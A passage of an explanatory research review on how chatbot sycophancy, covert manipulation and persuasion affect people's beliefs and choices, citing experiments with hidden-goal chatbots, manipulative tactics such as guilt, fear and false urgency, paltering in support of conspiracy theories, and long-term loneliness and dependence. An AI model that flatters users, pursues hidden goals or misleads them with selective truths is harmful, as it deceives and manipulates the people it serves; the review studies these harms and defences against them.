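Conlon and Schwardmann studied how consulting a sycophantic chatbot, instead of deciding alone, changes people's choices. They measured *polarisation*, the distance between the average choices of people who start out leaning in opposite directions. In one task, participants who leaned towards sending a stranger a substantial sum sent more than those who leaned towards sending little or nothing. If a sycophantic chatbot encourages each group's leaning, this gap should grow.

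Across the 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups' choices by about a fifth. Without a chat, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individual choices spread). The chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning towards the lower option by 0.103, a combined shift of 0.22.

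The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered participants more often than not in all 30 tasks. Yet the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the tasks, and ten of those reductions were statistically significant at a lenient 10 per cent level. Only one task, which asked how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a borderline significant increase. Conlon and Schwardmann found no kind of task, moral or financial, simple or complex, in which the chatbot reliably widened the gap.

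Few specialists expected this result. Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot turned out to be sycophantic. Of these, 82.3 per cent predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Only six (2.4 per cent) predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that its sycophancy would work in the opposite direction.

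Those six were right on both counts. The version instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time, and the narrowing shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations. More sycophancy therefore removed most of the chat's benefit, but didn't leave choices more polarised than no chat.

A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because we can't say whether a generous person who becomes a little less generous has made a better decision. In tasks with a correct answer, however, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat than without one. This is also evidence against the idea that the chatbot merely confused people into choosing more randomly. Participants also don't seem to have recognized the flattery and reacted against it, because then the more sycophantic version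 should have narrowed the gap further.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something. A participant who leans one way has probably overlooked a reason to lean the other, so a single opposing point may influence them more than several supporting ones. The same reasoning could explain why participants who at first misunderstood the task seemed to move more, but that difference could be due to chance.

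The paper also found that the more sycophantic chatbot raised participants' certainty more than the ordinary one did, but appeared to reduce their errors less. The difference in errors was not always statistically significant, but the pattern resembles the result of the number puzzle, where people gained confidence without becoming more accurate.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of control group. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots with each other and with decisions made without a chat. The gap between opposing groups was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, so sycophancy polarised choices relative to the ordinary chatbot. Compared with no chat, however, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and the more sycophantic one left it roughly unchanged. Cheng and colleagues made only the first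 kind of comparison because they had no group without a chatbot.

The studies also differ in how much contrary information the chatbot gave the user. In the number puzzle, a chatbot that fitted its examples to the user's guess gave none. In the quarrels, the endorsing chatbot often left out the other person's side. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the 30 tasks devoted nearly a quarter of its points to the option the participant was leaning against. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor.

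*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies of political opinions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, with 3,285 participants. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o with no special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme.

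In their third study, Rathje and colleagues used chatbots that supplied facts and chatbots that didn't. The sycophantic version left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable version did when both supplied facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results are consistent with the quarrel experiment, in which a warmer tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements, and the number puzzle, in which praise added little.

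Spoken conversations give a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people on their views about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The chatbot moved people towards whichever side the researchers had assigned to it, and more easily towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. When it had no assigned side, it still moved them towards that view.

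Nearly all the conversations contained what the researchers call social sycophancy, which includes softening disagreement until the user's view goes unchallenged. Sycophancy was related to how participants felt about the conversation but not to whether they changed their minds. But the researchers coded each conversation only as sycophantic or not, and almost all fell into the same category, so the study had little chance of detecting a link between sycophancy and changed minds. It does show that a chatbot can flatter people while its arguments persuade them away from their original view.

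The type of task matters too. In the 30 decision tasks, a participant's leaning was a first reaction to a problem they had read a minute earlier, and a correct answer often earned money, so they had little reason to defend that reaction. A person's account of a quarrel protects their self-respect, and people may have held their opinions about abortion through years of argument. New information probably has less effect on these views. This could explain why Rathje and colleagues found that a strongly sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme than those of the control group, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's most sycophantic version did not push choices further apart than no chat did.

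Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues asked about attitudes, Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices. An effect on one of these doesn't imply an effect on the others. In the 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together but had no detectable effect on the gap in how sure people were that the right answer lay on their own side. Someone who says they are less willing to apologise may still apologise when they next see the other person.

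The evidence is consistent with agreement pushing people further in the direction they already lean, and new, contrary information pulling them back. The net effect would then depend on how much the chatbot leaves out and how much the user didn't know. A good test would be an experiment on real quarrels that added a no-chat group and followed up to see who had apologised. This would combine the more personal subject with the more informative comparison.

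A chatbot with no special instructions can therefore be harmful in one setting and helpful in another. GPT-5.1 reinforced people's errors in the number puzzle, while GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's political views were. A single sycophancy score for each model would not show this difference.

### Do users want more agreement?

If users give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, companies that train models on those ratings will tend to make the models more sycophantic, which Cheng and colleagues consider a serious risk. In the quarrel experiment, participants rated the endorsing chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again (by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale). Many described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the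 disagreeable one as highly biased.

By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants were also somewhat less keen to use the same chatbot for a later task, though the evidence for this was borderline.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) reports two user studies that help to explain the disagreement. The studies used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no added instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one was instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

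All four versions answered 53 to 54 per cent of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the default, 44.7 per cent for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

In the first user study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default.

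The studies tested different levels of agreement, so these ratings seem to conflict with the other studies only if we assume that people always want more agreement or always want less.

| Study | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version | Which users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorses the user's actions | Disapproves of them | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validates the user's views | Challenges them | More agreeable |
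| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Affirms the user | Neutral, or challenges the user | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Puts accuracy first | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to be sycophantic | Default | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build the user's confidence | Ordinary consumer style | Less agreeable |

People clearly dislike a chatbot that challenges them, but they seem to gain little from one that agrees more than today's products do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. They found no steady rise in sycophancy among the 54 other models they tested. If so, user demand is unlikely to make chatbots much more sycophantic, but it also gives companies little reason to make them less so.

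Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, before choosing one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Each trial lasted only three turns, which may favour a chatbot that makes a good first impression.

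Preferences may also depend on what people want from the conversation. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn money by deciding well, so they may have resented empty encouragement. Someone describing a painful dispute may want comfort, and a chatbot that provides it has done part of what they asked.

Participants in Naveed and Fain's study may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because they disliked its manner. Its instructions also told it to be direct, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so the lower ratings don't prove that people object to accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, and nobody in the user study had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unwelcome right one.

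The four versions behaved very differently, but this had little effect on users' opinions. Participants changed their answers in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell after 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6 per cent with the default, but the evidence for that difference was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects.

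In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. The accuracy-first version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader scored the final emails from 0 to 5, and there was no detectable difference in quality. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since most adults can write a complaint about a noisy neighbour without much help.

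## Can a chatbot manipulate people, and do manipulative messages predict success?

A manipulative chatbot pushes people towards a goal that somebody else has chosen and usually hidden, whereas a sycophantic one pushes them further in the direction they already lean. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to move customers' savings into a risky fund. If the chatbot explains the fund's returns and risks and lets customers weigh them, it is using rational persuasion. If it makes customers feel like bad parents for keeping money in a savings account, it is manipulating them, even if every fact it mentions is true, because it relies on guilt instead of reasons. If it invents a deadline, it is also deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

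The researchers call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon" because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. They also count failed attempts as a harm, and those can be found in a transcript without measuring any change in the person. They therefore measured both *propensity*, which is how often a model produces manipulative messages, and *efficacy*, which is how much a conversation changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. If propensity reliably predicted efficacy, developers could count manipulative messages instead of running studies with human participants.

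### Policies, funds and supplements

The study consists of nine experiments, one on each of three subjects in each of three countries. It had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google reported some of the results when it released that model. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of these conditions:

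- **Explicit instructions.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Covert goal only.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
- **Cards.** Participants had no chatbot. They read short arguments on cards that favoured one side.

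People in the first two groups exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and then faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. The table shows the sums for American participants.

| Subject | Belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
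| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra $1 bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. None of the choices had an obviously wrong answer. For example, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30 per cent of them groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects.

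To count as having changed their belief, people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards had to cross the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the same side had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

### Counting manipulative messages

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics, which they call cues:

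- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- blaming or maligning another group;
- making users doubt their own perception;
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them, such as the news media;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one cue. A second language model judged every reply in the policy experiments. The team had checked this judge only on political conversations, so there are no propensity figures for finance or health.

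The judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time. The human raters may partly explain this low agreement. In a small exercise, experts agreed slightly with the judge (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but no more than chance with the lay raters (−0.05). The judge's figures are therefore better for comparing two conditions than for estimating exactly how often a model manipulates people.

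### Three times the tactics, similar results

In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was explicitly instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had a covert goal but no such instruction.

The effects on people differed much less. These percentages come from the study's published counts. "Belief strengthened" covers only people who began neutral or on the same side as the chatbot or cards, and "changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side.

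| Subject | Outcome | Explicit instructions | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
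| | Staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, both chatbots outperformed the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. But the chatbot that gave over three times as many manipulative replies was not detectably more effective than the other. Across all three subjects, only three of the 12 rows show a detectable difference between the two chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy and that evaluators need to measure both.

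That conclusion is sound, but the table doesn't show that manipulative instructions make no difference. Before rounding, the chatbot with explicit instructions had the higher rate in all 12 rows, and all three detectable differences (two in health, one in finance) were in its favour. Among people who started on the other side of a policy question, the 95 per cent interval for the extra share it won over runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points, and a 10-point effect would matter in an election. The two chatbots' prompts also differed in more than tactics, since only one included an instruction not to deceive.

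Without propensity figures for finance and health, tactics can be compared with outcomes only in the policy experiments. The 8.8 per cent rate may not apply to the other subjects either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which evaluated several leading models, found no stable tendency to manipulate across tasks.

### What the cards did

In the health experiments, the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. It strengthened the beliefs of 50 per cent of the people who began neutral or on its side, compared with 58 per cent for the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95 per cent interval 0.58 to 0.93). The health cards were written as reviews by ordinary users, which may have made them unusually convincing. The chatbot also seems to have been dull, as participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive.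 The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its prompt.

The explicit chatbot strengthened fewer people's beliefs in finance (49 per cent) than in policy (56) or health (59). Its odds ratio against the cards was still much higher in finance (4.76) than in policy (1.46), because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's beliefs. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence that people are more vulnerable over money, though a larger share did change sides with the chatbot in finance than in policy or health.

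The cards were one-sided too, so the odds ratios measure what the chatbot added to one-sided reading and leave out any harm from the slant itself. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the advantage in finance may have come simply from discussing an unfamiliar subject.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in five of 12. On health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up for something or part with money. These comparisons pooled the conditions, so they show how readily people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the chatbot contributed. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions whatever they had read. Even so, a developer couldn't assume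 that a rate measured in the US holds in India.

### Do particular tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in belief and behaviour. Conversations in which the chatbot maligned another group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, tended to produce more change in belief.

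These correlations don't show that frightening people backfires. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and a chatbot responds to the person it is talking to. If it uses guilt mainly when someone is resisting, guilt will be correlated with failure even if it helps a little. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

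A better test is to assign the tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Participants considered imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good response and three harmful ones. One chatbot was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3 per cent with the hidden goal and 41.5 per cent with the goal and tactics. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60 per cent with either manipulative chatbot and much lower with the neutral one, for which the paper gives two figures, 28.3 and 35.8 per cent.

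Unlike the DeepMind study, this design includes a neutral chatbot for comparison and defines the harmful options in advance. But with only about 39 people per chatbot in each type of problem, it could have missed a moderate effect of the tactics. The tactics may also have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose chatbot had only the goal.

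Tactics may matter more for actions than for beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned eight strategies in their petition experiment, and supplying facts raised signing the least, by 16 percentage points. The other seven, which included stirring emotions and evoking future regret, raised it by an average of 20 points. Their advantage over facts is modest because every strategy worked, and emotional appeals aren't always manipulative.

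*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation can predict changes in belief. In the study, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Scores from a better model might predict belief change more accurately, but the result agrees with DeepMind's.

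### Persuading with information

The largest experiments suggest that the amount of information in a chatbot's messages, more than manipulative tactics, changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be persuasive. Some methods from psychology, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

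Each additional checkable claim was correlated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides experimental support. Chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been able to practise against it.

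Supplying information is surely rational persuasion in some cases, but the extra claims were often less reliable. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

This exposes a weakness in both of DeepMind's measures. Efficacy counts everyone who changed their mind, including people who accepted a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Some chatbots argued for the safe fund and others for the risky one, so a shift in the intended direction wasn't necessarily bad for anyone. Propensity, on the other hand, can miss manipulation. The definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, but none of the eight cues covers false or misleading facts in general, so a chatbot could persuade people with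 misleading statistics and score zero. This may be one reason why the two measures don't match.

### When the conclusion is false

A study of conspiracy theories gives a clearer measure of harm, because an automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories discussed as false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

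| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

On average, the first two versions of the chatbot were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. But the largest shifts were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when it did so, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory.

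A simple instruction to be accurate removed most of the harmful effect and left the corrective one nearly intact. This was partly because the model didn't promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was about a third smaller than the standard version's.

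The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. Only 5.9 per cent of the chatbot's claims for the theory were now false, down from 22.8 per cent. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would object to few of them. In the number puzzle, correct examples similarly led people to a wrong conclusion.

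Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, which seems to conflict with the effect of the accuracy instruction. The most likely explanation is that the studies covered different subjects. There are true arguments on both sides of most political questions but few for a false conspiracy theory, so a rule against falsehoods weakens the case for a conspiracy theory much more than the case for a political position. The instruction to fabricate was also a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

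After the first experiment, people whose chatbot had promoted a theory were told that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Beliefs that a chatbot has just created are therefore not hard to undo. But this correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. Someone misled at home is unlikely to receive a similar correction.

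The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build this resistance into a capable model, though most had not at that time.

Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theories, the share of people who would publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it promoted them, the share rose by 8.8 points at most, and even that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, so a study that measured only posts would have missed most of the harm.

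### Showing people the tactics

An accuracy instruction protects users only if the chatbot's operator wants to protect them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a defence on the user's side, an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then tags each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting them and the hidden goal it may serve.

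The researchers analysed the responses of 488 Americans who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. People using the interface still went along with the chatbot in 40.5 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent.

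It isn't clear which part of the interface protected people, because everyone who saw the tags also saw the general warning and could read about the hidden goal. A group that received only the warning would have shown whether naming the tactics adds any protection. The protection might have come from revealing the goal, since Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with a hidden goal influenced people even without prescribed tactics.

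The tags were also more accurate than any that a real product could offer, because the chatbot planned which tactic to use before each reply and the interface took the tag from that plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but when two of them labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched either person's. An interface that relied on such a model would miss some manipulation and label some honest replies as manipulative. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show how much good advice people would reject because of a false tag.

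## How are harms studied that build up slowly or strike few people?

The experiments on manipulation and sycophancy mostly measured people's beliefs within minutes of a single conversation, so they miss gradual change. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may slowly come to prefer it to friends, though the shift on any one evening is too small to measure. The experiments also miss severe but rare episodes, such as a delusion or a suicidal crisis. An ordinary experiment includes too few people to catch one, and researchers cannot ethically induce one.

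*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, describes several cases in which harm followed months of chatbot use. In one, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Researchers can learn from the record of such a case what the chatbot wrote, but not how many other users are in similar danger or what would have happened to this user without the chatbot.

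An uneventful trial does not prove that a chatbot is safe. Suppose 1,000 people use one for a month and none has a crisis. By a rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly crisis rate is about three divided by the number of people, or 0.3 per cent. The true rate could still be one user in 400, which would mean 250,000 crises a month among 100 million users.

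### Trials that last for weeks

Randomised trials can detect gradual change if they last long enough. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports tests of chatbots that try to befriend their users. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from another team at the institute, examines whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed in 2026.

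| Trial | People | Contact with the chatbot | Share who finished | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | At least five minutes a day for 28 days | 39% | Text or voice, and different topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 89% | Warmer and colder versions of one model |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation, with a survey two to three weeks later | About 95% | A chat about hobbies |
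| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 sessions over three weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |

The ChatGPT trial lost the most participants. Fang and colleagues analysed only 981 of those who enrolled, partly because they excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, wrote too little or failed to complete a survey within 72 hours of it being sent. People who can keep to such a routine for a month may be unusually stable, so the results may not hold for users with more chaotic lives. The researchers also monitored participants for extreme use and found none.

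The trial's best-known result is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

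The researchers didn't randomly assign people to use ChatGPT more, so this result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. A bad week may lead someone to use the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened in their lives afterwards.

A computer randomly assigned the format and the topic. After adjustment for daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on loneliness than people who typed. But this adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because the voice versions led people to use ChatGPT for longer (5.56 and 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text). It compares typical voice users with people who typed for about six minutes a day, who were unusually keen text users and may have differed in other ways.

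Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups over the month. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Kirk and colleagues were worried about chatbots' warmth, so they randomised it. They used a *steering vector*, a numerical pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. By changing the vector's strength, they made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion and confided in the user. On a scale where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, they put the typical chatbot released in 2025 at 0.28.

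In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-day experiment would have overstated how much people liked these chatbots and missed the growing attachment.

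Missing something isn't a harm in itself, and much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues are more concerned that people became sadder to stop while feeling less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed and getting no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found a comparable shift in where people would turn for advice. Participants generally preferred close friends and family to the chatbot, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. But they didn't feel significantly less understood by those people, and they didn't rate themselves more highly compared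 with the average person.

The chatbots in that trial forgot each conversation when it ended. Many products now remember their users, which could make the effect stronger. But the trial may also overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support was likely to do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, which is some evidence that isolated users are not the only ones affected, though a trial of this size could miss a difference between such groups.

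Benefits can build up slowly too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which students given the well-being app Flourish became less lonely than the control group and felt a stronger sense of belonging, though both effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04). A companion designed to support people and one designed to hold their attention may well have opposite effects, so an average effect across all chatbots would mean little.

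None of the four trials in the table followed people for more than about a month, so they can't show whether the small effects grow, level off or fade over a year.

### Do people act on the advice?

A harmful belief does more damage if the person acts on it. In the advice trial, participants talked to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. The rate stayed above 60 per cent even for advice that a language model judged to have serious or irreversible consequences. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

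About 76 per cent of participants who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the share by about 16 percentage points. "Following advice" may cover anything from trying a new recipe to leaving a job.

Nobody checked what those participants had actually done, and what people say about an adviser can be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

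Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice lowered well-being compared with the chat about hobbies, but the groups no longer differed by the follow-up. The researchers blocked and replaced any reply that their software classed as harmful, so this null result cannot show how following bad advice affects people.

The researchers reviewed the messages flagged by the filter by hand and found that 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. But a conversation contains many messages, so 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1 per cent, would have met at least one harmful message within 20 minutes. Rates per message, per conversation and per person can differ greatly, and most published figures on severe harm are per message or per conversation.

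### Searching 1.5 million conversations

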